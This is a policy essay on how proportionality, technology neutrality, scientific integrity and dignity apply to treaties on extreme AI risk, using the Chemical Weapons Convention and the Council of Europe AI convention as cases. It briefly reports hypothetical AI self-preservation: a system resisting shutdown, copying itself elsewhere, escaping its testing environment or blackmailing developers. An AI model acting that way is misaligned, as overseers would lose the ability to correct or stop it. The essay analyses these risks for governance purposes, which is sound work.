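# Principles for governing extreme AI risk: proportionality, technology neutrality, scientific integrity and human dignity in international agreements

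## What the four principles mean and where they come from

International texts on artificial intelligence (AI) keep returning to the same four principles. Restrictions should be proportionate to risk. Rules should not depend on a particular technology. Decisions should rest on sound science, and people should remain the purpose of the rules. All four appear in some form in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI that governments agreed among themselves. (The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries.)

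Lawyers and regulators first developed the four principles for pharmacies, mobile telephones and pollution, not for AI, and several of the terms acquired more than one meaning. This ambiguity does little damage in a general declaration, but it matters a good deal in binding rules for the most capable AI systems, where drafters fear a catastrophe.

### Extreme AI risk and frontier systems

Extreme AI risk is the possibility that AI causes or enables catastrophic harm across borders because people misuse it or lose control of it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe misuse as including cyber attacks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They treat loss of control as the gravest kind of malfunction and note that experts disagree about how likely it is or how soon it might happen.

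Extreme risk is a broader term than existential risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanent and drastic damage to its future. A pandemic engineered with an AI system's help that killed ten million people would be extreme but not existential. The lower threshold for extreme risk is less clear. California's legislators tried to set one in their 2024 bill on frontier models, which the governor vetoed. One of the bill's "critical harms" was mass casualties, or at least 500 million dollars of damage, caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A single bad cyber attack could cause that much damage, so the category covered events of very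 different sizes.

A frontier system is an AI model or system at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The definition is deliberately relative because a system at the frontier today will be ordinary in a few years. A rule that names a product or sets a fixed threshold, such as the amount of training computation that many proposals use to identify these systems, will gradually stop matching the systems it was meant to cover unless someone keeps revising it.

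Governments took up the subject quickly. Druzin and colleagues report that the British deputy prime minister told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that the UN Secretary-General spoke of an "existential threat" at Davos four months later. Britain's AI safety institute published the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, with contributions from 33 countries. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons why researchers want agreements between states as well as national laws: checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, the harms cross borders, and states that compete with one another may neglect safety.

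### Two meanings of proportionality

A judge and a regulator can both call a rule proportionate and mean different things by it.

Courts use proportionality to test restrictions. Galetta (2021) traces the test's structure in German law to a 1958 case about pharmacies, in which the Federal Constitutional Court set out three steps: suitability, necessity, and proportionality in the strict sense. According to Remien's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012), the European Court of Justice developed a similar test, apparently modelled mainly on German administrative law. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), the Court of Justice stated the test for a ban on an economic activity. The ban must be an appropriate means to a legitimate aim. If several measures would serve that aim, the legislature must choose the least onerous. The disadvantages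 must also not be out of proportion to what the ban achieves.

Suitability is easy to satisfy, because a measure passes unless it looks clearly unsuitable when the legislature enacts it. On Remien's reading, the final weighing of burden against benefit plays a marginal part when the Court reviews national restrictions on trade and movement. Necessity matters most in those cases, and the restricting state has to prove it with facts and an analysis. The Court applies the same test much less strictly to the EU's own legislature. When Germany challenged the European rules on the banana market, the Court asked only whether they were "manifestly inappropriate".

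Regulators usually use "proportionality" to mean that the duties in a scheme should rise with the risk, an approach called risk-proportionate regulation. Risk here is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A fault that would kill 100 people, with a probability of one in a hundred each year, has an expected toll of one death a year. An event that would kill eight billion people, with a probability of one in a million, has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. Very unlikely catastrophes can therefore justify heavy duties.

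The weak point of this calculation is the probability estimate. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of an existential threat from AI claim that its probability is unclear and that nobody can rule it out, not that the probability is high. If the probability in the second example lay anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred, the expected toll would be between 8,000 and 80 million. A regulator who scales duties to the expected toll must first choose a probability, and that choice almost entirely determines how strict the duties are.

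A rule can be proportionate in the regulator's sense and still fail the judge's test. Suppose a government sorts AI models into three tiers by expected harm. It asks nothing of developers in the lowest tier, requires a safety report in the middle tier and bans the sale of models in the top tier. The duties rise with the risk, as the regulator's sense requires. But if the danger in the top tier comes entirely from requests for help with pathogens, and a filter would stop those requests as surely as the ban does, the ban fails at the necessity step. The European Court has reasoned this way many times about ordinary goods. In its judgments on the German beer purity law and on French foie gras, it held that a label listing a product's contents could serve the same purpose as a rule reserving the product's name.

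The words "as surely as" are crucial to the example because a less restrictive measure defeats a ban only if it achieves the same result. For frontier systems, whether it does is usually the point in dispute. Remien reports that the case law also lets a state require authorisation in advance where a later check would come too late to be effective. When harm is irreversible, a later check comes too late almost by definition, so a licensing duty that would be excessive for most products might survive the test for a frontier system.

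### What technology neutrality is neutral about

Technology neutrality entered policy through electronic commerce. In 1997 the Clinton White House published a framework for trade over the Internet. It worried, among other things, that governments would assume that rules from sixty years of telephone and broadcasting regulation fitted the new medium. International Information Programs' *Electronic Communications* reproduces the framework's principles for drafting commercial law, which included that rules should "neither require nor assume a particular technology" and should be forward looking, so as not to hinder future technologies. In the same framework, the White House told governments to recognise the Internet's unique qualities and tailor their policies to them. So even at the start, neutrality was compatible with treating a new technology as a special case.

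Technology neutrality also became a principle of European telecommunications law. Before 2002, the telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules. The European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), known as the Framework Directive, put them under one regime. Kamecke and Körber (2008), in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework*, quote its definition of neutral regulation as regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology. The definition still allowed proportionate steps to promote particular services, such as digital television. Kamecke and Körber thought the principle was widely accepted but poorly understood. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, had already complained that its supporters used it in several different senses.

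What happened under the directive supports them. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, describe how regulators applied one competition test to every network but imposed very different obligations because the markets differed. Mobile operators were largely unregulated at the retail level, while the dominant fixed-line companies had heavy obligations, and some access obligations applied only to copper networks. In 2009 European legislators went further and made neutrality the norm for radio spectrum licences, so an operator with a second-generation licence could, with the regulator's permission, use it to run fourth-generation equipment. Even then neutrality was partial, because engineers divide up the spectrum with some technology in mind, and the division favours that technology.

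For AI it helps to keep three senses apart.

Technology neutrality means that a duty depends on a system's purpose, effect or capability, whatever technique was used to build it. A law about "large language models" is not technology-neutral, because a developer might reach the same dangerous capability with a different technique.

Neutrality between makers means the duty is the same whoever builds the system. A law that named the five largest developers would cover any technique they used but would not apply to a sixth company. A rule can also favour a maker without naming one. Maxwell and Bourreau point out that when a regulator prescribes a technical solution, strong firms have the means to lobby for the one that suits them.

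Durability over time means that the rule still covers its target after the technology has changed. This was the "forward looking" half of the American formula, and it is the hardest of the three to achieve. The OECD defines an AI system by function, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This is about as neutral between techniques as a definition can be, but the OECD's members rewrote it in November 2023, four years after adopting the original, partly to make clear that it covered generative AI.

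Technology-neutral rules have a drawback that matters more for frontier AI than it did for telephones. A rule that states the result and leaves the method open is called a performance standard, and a regulator has to measure the result to enforce it. Maxwell and Bourreau think such standards are generally good for innovation, but they accept that these may be the wrong tool where compliance is hard to verify and the danger is high, as with safety at nuclear power plants. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Maxwell and Bourreau also argue that neutrality becomes more important as a technology's path becomes less certain, because a regulator who picks a method is more likely to pick the wrong one. The path of frontier AI is uncertain too, so treaty drafters have to decide which consideration should win. Experience with telecommunications does not settle this, because an error there led to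 an inefficient network rather than a serious danger.

### Dignity, control and survival

"Human-centric" is the vaguest of the four ideas. A text that declares AI should serve people may have any of three objectives in view.

The oldest is individual dignity. The OECD lists dignity, along with equality, privacy and individual autonomy, among the values that those who build and run AI systems should respect. This protects people affected by a particular system, who should, for instance, have enough information to challenge an output that harms them. Being able to challenge an output helps an applicant rejected by a bank's model, but it gives no protection against a released pathogen.

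Human control is a different aim. The OECD text calls for human agency and oversight, and a 2024 revision added a call for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It is doubtful that engineers could always supply such a mechanism. Druzin and colleagues list ways a very advanced system might defeat an off switch: it might resist because being switched off would frustrate its goal, have copied itself elsewhere, or run so much critical infrastructure that stopping it would itself be a disaster. These arguments concern systems more capable than people, and Druzin and colleagues present them as possibilities that nobody can prudently exclude.

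The third objective is human survival. Druzin and colleagues derive it from the right to life in international human rights law, which in their view obliges states to act against threats to life in advance. On that argument, survival is an extension of an individual right, but in practice it points to different measures because it protects everyone at once, including people who never use an AI system.

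Human survival, human control and human dignity do not always go together. A government with complete control of a surveillance system satisfies the aim of human control while violating the dignity of the people it watches. Druzin and colleagues describe a case in which people have lost control of a powerful AI that still acts for their good. Humanity survives, and may even flourish, but no longer decides anything. Someone who cared only about survival would have little reason to object to this outcome, but Druzin and colleagues rank it well below keeping control of a benign system, though above losing control of a hostile one.

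### Scientific integrity and precaution

Scientific integrity, as applied to AI risk, means producing and using evidence honestly, independently and in a way others can check, with the uncertainty stated. Honesty includes reporting results that embarrass whoever paid for the test. Independence concerns who runs the test. Evidence is checkable if another team can repeat the work or at least inspect it. The OECD asks for something close to part of this when it calls on governments to develop internationally comparable indicators and gather an evidence base, but its stated purpose is to track AI and progress on its own principles, not to address catastrophic risk.

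Stating the uncertainty is currently the hardest part. Evidence about a frontier system usually comes from evaluations, which are tests of what it can do. In 2025 Scholefield and colleagues called these an immature science, because small changes in a test's wording could shift the score significantly and nobody could list in advance every scenario in which a system might do harm. Britain's AI safety institute had said that its own evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. An honest report of such a test has to include that asymmetry, even when a simpler verdict would be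 more useful to the people waiting for it.

The precautionary principle is one answer to what a government should do with evidence like this. Its best-known wording is in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective action to protect the environment.

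Principle 15 is narrower than its reputation suggests. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay but leaves other reasons available. Because it refers to "cost-effective" measures, a government relying on it would still have to show that its measure was worth the cost. The text also concerns the environment, and lawyers dispute how far the principle applies beyond it.

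Precaution is compatible with scientific integrity, because a government can report its doubts in full and still act. It is harder to reconcile with proportionality as judges apply it, which requires a state to prove with exact facts that its restriction is necessary. A state will struggle to do that when those facts are missing. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and whether the burden of proof falls on the government that wants to restrict or on the developer who wants to proceed.

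### Two voluntary texts

The OECD asks for "a systematic risk management approach" at each phase of a system's life and recommends that governments regulate by outcome, that is, through performance standards. By the time of the update described in the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles. The principles list bias, threats to human rights (including safety, security and privacy), and harm to labour and intellectual property as risks, but not catastrophe. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to meet, but it is not legally binding.

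The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of large advanced economies set up in 2023, comes closer to frontier systems. Its guiding principles say that organisations developing advanced AI should match their precautions to the risks, test their systems before and after release with outside testers taking part, and publish what the systems can and cannot do. The G7 also said that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Read literally, that limit is stricter than anything in the OECD text, because it does not weigh benefits against risks. But it is also voluntary, and each developer decides which risks are substantial.

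Binding agreements cannot leave the principles this open. The answers to four questions show how any treaty, law or proposal on extreme AI risk applies them. Is a duty triggered by a purpose, a capability, an amount of computation or the name of a product? How strict is the duty, and would a milder one have worked as well? Who supplies the evidence, and who has to act or wait when the evidence is insufficient? Does the duty protect the individual dealing with the machine, the people who are supposed to be in charge of it, or everyone alive?

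## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a disarmament treaty that came into force in April 1997 and has 193 members. Member states may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

Many poisons have ordinary industrial uses, and chemists keep inventing new ones. People writing rules for frontier AI face a similar difficulty. A treaty that banned substances by name would have hurt honest manufacturers and gone out of date, so the Convention defines its ban by purpose and lists specific chemicals in a separate annex for inspectors to work from.

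### Article II, step by step

Article II defines a "toxic chemical" very broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. The definition applies regardless of the chemical's origin or method of production. It covers chlorine and, at a high enough dose, many medicines.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Most laws leave a substance legal until someone bans it, but under the Convention the holder needs an exception.

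The convention's exceptions are broad. They cover industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes, as well as protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Whether tear gas is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. Police may use it against rioters, but Article I forbids soldiers to use identical canisters as a method of warfare.

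The Convention requires both a permitted purpose and types and quantities of chemicals consistent with it. A laboratory may hold a few grams of nerve agent to test an antidote, but two tonnes would count as a weapon, whatever purpose its director claimed. Because inspectors can measure how much a laboratory holds, this condition lets them partly check its intentions.

The definition is technology-neutral in all the ways that matter for AI. It applies to any technique and any maker, and it covers chemicals invented after 1997. It also addresses much of what a court would examine under the necessity step of a proportionality test. A ban on all toxic chemicals would close the chemical industry. Because this ban allows peaceful uses, states could accept it as absolute, without weighing harms and benefits in each case.

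### Why inspectors need lists

An inspector relying only on Article II would have to ask what every chemical at a factory was for. The Convention's Annex on Chemicals narrows the task with three schedules, or lists, of chemicals. Article II states that the schedules identify chemicals for verification, so a chemical that isn't listed can still be banned as a weapon.

Kelle (2022), who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, asks in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* how anyone responsible for compliance could know whether a chemical is meant as a weapon. With a list, they only have to check whether a molecule matches a description, although Kelle warns that even this is hard for officials who are not chemists. Companies can also use lists to see what they must declare, and laboratories can use them to build up reference data for identifying samples.

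Schedule 1 lists the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as warfare agents, along with the precursors for the last stage of making them. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state may carry out declarable work on them at one small production facility, one facility for protective purposes, and one or more for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must declare a new facility at least 180 days before work begins and conclude an agreement with the OPCW about it. The OPCW then carries out an initial inspection. Every year the state reports the facility's past and planned activities.

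Duties are lighter for chemicals on the other two schedules. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks but can also be used to make mustard gas. Under the treaty's verification rules, a plant must declare amounts above one tonne a year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The threshold for these chemicals is 30 tonnes a year.

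This is risk-proportionate regulation, but the schedules do not rank chemicals by danger alone. Phosgene is extremely poisonous, yet it is on the least strict schedule because industry needs so much of it that Schedule 1 controls would be unworkable. The strictness of the duties therefore depends partly on the burden on legitimate users, which a judge assessing proportionality would also weigh.

Research remains legal at every level. In 2016, scientists at a laboratory that the OPCW designates to analyse samples made a very small amount of a compound related to the Novichok nerve agents and published the measurements that identify it. Defenders need such work, and a ban on handling dangerous chemicals for any purpose would have stopped it.

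### Novichok before and after listing

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, as the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts. The 1997 schedules did not mention them, though a few related compounds happened to fall within a broad family on Schedule 2. The general ban still applied, so a Novichok agent intended for killing was a chemical weapon from the day the Convention came into force.

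The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into the agents in 2011. Its scientists advise the organisation's Director-General, and states decide what to do with the advice. Published accounts disagreed about the agents' chemical structure, and the Board had no information that could confirm any of them. The schedules did not change for the next seven years.

On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. An OPCW team took its own samples, and several designated laboratories, working independently, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. That summer the same agent killed a person in nearby Amesbury.

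The Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, asked the Board for advice in May 2018. In July the Board recommended that states consider changing the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October, and Russia submitted a rival one in November.

Much of the disagreement was about breadth. The joint proposal described two families of molecules that, by an estimate Kelle gives, contained about 300 billion theoretically possible structures, not counting some variants. Russia's version of the same families covered seven. Russia objected that the wider text might include substances of fairly low toxicity, while academic critics thought both proposals left gaps. Even a listing this broad imposes little burden if few people work with the chemicals. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), reports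 that officials consulted industry and found no current or past interest in the chemicals, and so no economic cost.

Scientific criteria constrained the politics at one point. The Director-General's evaluation found that one of the five groups in Russia's package did not meet the conditions for Schedule 1, and the OPCW's Executive Council rejected the package in February 2019. Russia later dropped that group, and the member states adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes, the first since the treaty came into force, took effect on 7 June 2020.

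Listing the agents brought them under routine checks. A state that was already working on them at an undeclared facility and intended to continue in 2021 had to declare the facility by 2 October 2020. States also had to notify the OPCW of transfers. The Wire quoted Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, as saying that the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals".

That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. It combined features of two of the new entries but was not covered by either. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The general ban again covered the agent, but it was hard to enforce. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a long file of documents that did not answer them.

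The states could have gone further by requesting a challenge inspection under the Convention over Navalny, but none did. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that any member can request such an inspection against another. It can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the state concerned cannot refuse it, though three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop it. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have produced more than circumstantial evidence and is certain that it would have divided the members further.

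The general ban worked as a precautionary rule throughout, since it covered agents whose structure the OPCW's scientists could not confirm. The duties to declare the agents and admit inspectors came only after the poisonings had supplied the evidence. That delay is bad even for a weapon that kills one person at a time, and a treaty on a risk whose first instance might be a catastrophe would need some way to list a danger before anyone has demonstrated it.

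### Writing the same clause for AI

An AI clause modelled on Article II might define any AI system able to cause mass harm as a weapon, unless its developer intends it for a permitted purpose and the system's type and scale fit that purpose. This clause has three problems.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose for an inspector to identify. In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company altered medical software designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it generated them instead. Most of the program was unchanged, but within hours it had produced some 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The convention's check on quantity does not help either, because a single copy of a dangerous model is enough to cause harm. The nearest substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which the EU's AI Act relies on. It indicates roughly how capable a model is, but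 not its intended use.

Another difficulty is that AI models are easy to copy. Making nerve agent in quantity takes a plant, precursors and storage, and inspectors can watch workers destroy a stockpile. A trained model is a file, so its owner can delete one copy in front of an inspector and keep another hidden. Wasil and colleagues look instead to inspections of data centres, access to code, and hardware that would alert an international authority to unauthorised use. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but these checks are better suited to monitoring a model's training or large-scale use than to tracing a stolen copy.

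The third problem is the most serious, because loss of control requires no hostile intent. A laboratory that builds a system for medical research and then loses control of it has met the purpose test throughout. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The general purpose criterion would likewise not have made that gas a weapon, because the company was making pesticide. The Convention leaves such accidents to industrial safety law.

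With AI, people may not be the only source of intent. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, contrasts a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, with a superintelligent system, which would be a threat in its own right. This matters to a treaty drafter even if no such system exists, because a test that looks only at human purposes would not cover one. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, used a test based on the AI's behaviour in September 2026. New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". This test would be as technology-neutral as the Convention's purpose test, but an inspector would need evaluations to apply it.

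A treaty could also ban whole types of AI system, whatever their purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities. It would restrict some research that a treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would permit.

### The case for using it as a model

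Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. But Afina and Lewis wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. Past agreements show that rival states can accept intrusive rules on a dangerous technology, but not which rules would work for software.

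The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, also defines its ban by purpose, but unlike the chemical treaty, it has no schedules or inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and from 1973 ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, that employed over 50,000 people. Western governments learned of its scale from defectors, the first of them in 1989. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification. The purpose-based ban did not expose Biopreparat, though one case cannot prove that inspectors would have caught it.

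Inspections do not guarantee compliance either. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW established this and suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, but Russia used its UN Security Council veto to protect Syria from stronger measures. An AI treaty that relied on the Council for enforcement would give a veto to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

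The Convention's wording has aged well. It does not mention terrorists, yet in December 2001 its members set up a working group on terrorism without amending it. The feature that seems most worth copying is its combination of a broad prohibition that nobody has to update and a technical annex that experts can help revise. An AI agreement's annex would have to change much faster, though. The new entries took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning, and AI developers can replace their leading models several times in that period.

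## The Council of Europe AI convention: human dignity as a treaty duty

The Council of Europe's framework convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it covers the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Like the general half of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it sets broad duties without naming a technology. It has no technical annex or inspectors.

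European governments founded the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 46 members, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. The drafters of the AI convention worked within the Council's mandate. None of the seven principles they agreed on is about catastrophe, so the treaty's value against extreme AI risk depends on how far human rights law can be extended to cover it.

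### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Mexico, had joined the negotiations. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May.

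The treaty is therefore not in force. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member, and none of its 27 countries has signed in its own name. Unless some of them do, the three ratifications must come from other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Even if four more ratifications had arrived in October 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

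A signature has some legal effect on its own. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report, points to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which bars a signatory from defeating a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mostly lets governments show that they support AI rules based on human rights. Portfolio suggests that ratification has been delayed because it may require a vote in parliament or new national rules, and because entry into force would set up a Conference of the Parties to interpret the text and monitor how states apply it.

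### The working articles

Article 2 takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 revision. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), a non-binding commentary on the treaty, describes the definition as abstract enough to stay valid as technology changes. The definition covers both a bank's credit model and a frontier system, and the treaty has no separate category for the most capable systems.

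Article 1 of the Council of Europe's convention requires each state to adopt or maintain measures to give effect to the treaty. These must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which makes the regulation proportionate to risk. Each state assesses the risk itself and chooses its own measures, which may be new laws, existing laws or administrative guidance. The difficulty with unknown probabilities also applies here. One government might think a catastrophe is a thousand times more likely than its neighbour does, and both could comply with very different rules.

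Article 7 requires states to have measures that respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The Council of Europe's commentary defines dignity as the inherent worth of every person, whatever their background or circumstances. It also states that work on AI systems should not dehumanise people, reduce them to "mere data points", or present machines as human in a way that interferes with dignity. The commentary defines autonomy as the capacity to make choices and live freely, which for AI means that people should have control over how the technology is used in their lives and how it affects them.

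Article 16 contains the duties closest to a safety regime. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, both in advance and repeatedly over a system's life. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* (Marcu, 2024), these measures should, where appropriate, include monitoring, documentation, attention to the views of people whose rights are at stake, and tests before a system's first use and after any significant modification. The commentary adds that assessors should consider how long a harm would last and whether it would be reversible. This helps with extreme risk because multiplying probability by severity can easily leave out irreversibility.

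The evidence would come largely from the developers. Under the commentary, testing "may include" access for independent auditors, so a state can leave them out. Article 16 also has no equivalent of the precautionary principle. It requires states to look for risks in advance but does not specify who should act, or wait, when the search is inconclusive.

The article's last paragraph obliges each state to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another appropriate measure on uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The commentary would reserve bans for unacceptable risks. It suggests that governments first examine whether they could mitigate the danger in some other way, which is close to the necessity step of a proportionality test. It also suggests that they set up reviews so that they can lift a ban later.

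The duty is only to consider a ban on certain "uses", so a government could fulfil it without asking whether a laboratory should train a particular model. Such a ban comes too late if the dangerous event is the training itself, or a theft of the model before anyone has used it.

### Why the negotiators chose principles

A December 2020 feasibility study by a Council of Europe committee gave three reasons for preferring a framework convention to a detailed one: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to commit to a framework, and rigid rules might hold back innovation. The drafters then wrote the principles at what the commentary calls "a high level of generality", so that states could apply them in changing contexts. The Council of Europe describes the result as "essentially technology-neutral".

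General wording also suited the main negotiators politically, whatever its merits for a changing technology. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, draws on interviews about the negotiations and finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated them. The Commission was still working on the EU's own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Its officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Congress was still debating whether to pass a comprehensive federal law, so American officials had none to negotiate from. They therefore supported high-level principles and wanted the treaty to cover only public uses of AI.

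The convention does well on technology neutrality. Its duties apply to any AI technique and any developer, and they should go out of date slowly. Article 1 also lets states rely on laws that apply regardless of the technology, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

This approach makes the convention less precise. Early drafts gave people affected by AI specific rights, including a right to have a human review a decision, but the July 2023 draft omitted them. The final text requires remedies where an AI system "significantly" affects human rights, and each state decides what is significant. Suppose two parties examine the same model and find that it gives some help to people who want to make a pathogen. One judges this incompatible with the right to life and forbids the model's sale, while the other considers the risk manageable and asks for a warning in the user manual. It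 would be hard to show that either had broken the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention solves this problem with its schedules. The AI treaty has no equivalent, although its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. The Conference of the Parties could recommend an interpretation, but it would not be binding. An amendment would take effect only after every party had accepted it. The drafters meant amendments mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and thought states could make major changes through amending protocols.

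### What the treaty leaves out

Article 3 lets a state exempt activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but other international law still applies to them. If a human rights treaty covers such an activity and the activity interferes with rights, it must be necessary and must be proportionate in the sense judges use. The commentary limits the exemption to the security activity itself. If an intelligence agency and a hospital use the same model, the convention still covers the hospital's use, and it also covers ordinary police work.

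The treaty does not cover national defence. The Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes defence from the organisation's work, so this was less of a concession than it looks. The exclusion still has a serious effect on extreme risk, because no state has to apply the treaty to an AI system that its army builds.

The convention also does not cover research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

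The treaty's coverage of private companies caused the most trouble. When a company acts on behalf of a public authority, the state must apply the treaty to it directly. For all other companies, the state must "address" the risks, either by applying the treaty's principles and duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the commentary says may be administrative or voluntary. The state must declare which option it has chosen. Marcu's summary mentions only companies working for the state, which makes the treaty look narrower than it is.

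Three signatories had made this declaration by October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, which has separate rules for the most capable models. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had not made a declaration.

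### A privately built frontier model before release

Suppose the treaty is in force and a company in a ratifying state trains a frontier model that might help a novice make a pathogen. The company does no work for the government.

The research exemption normally applies during training. It also covers a test in which staff ask the model biology questions on an isolated computer. It probably does not cover a test in which the model can act on the open internet, because that could interfere with the rights of people outside the laboratory. This limit on the exemption would suit the case of AI that escapes its testing environment, one of Volker Türk's examples of AI that is too powerful. But somebody has to recognise the danger before the test begins, and the treaty creates no general duty for companies to tell the authorities what they are about to test.

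A decision to release the model changes its legal position, partly retroactively. According to the commentary, systems made available after research must in principle comply with the treaty "including in regard to their design and development". A developer that plans a release therefore has reason to assess and document risks from the start, and Article 16 calls for testing before first use. The treaty is less clear about a model the company keeps for its own engineers. It does not define "made available for use", so a state could treat months of heavy internal use as research.

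How far the convention's duties reach a company depends on the state, because no article binds developers directly. If Norway ratified, it would have to ensure, by law or in some other way, that developers assess and reduce the risks. Ukraine could instead publish guidance and ask for voluntary commitments. The EU's declaration refers to companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. It does not mention companies that only develop them, though it notes that other EU law may also apply.

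Suppose the tests show that the model helps novices. The state must make sure that someone addresses the risk, and it must consider restricting the dangerous use. It may decide that a filter is enough. The treaty does not forbid the release, but a stricter government still can, because Article 22 preserves any national law that gives people wider protection.

### Dignity and the right to life

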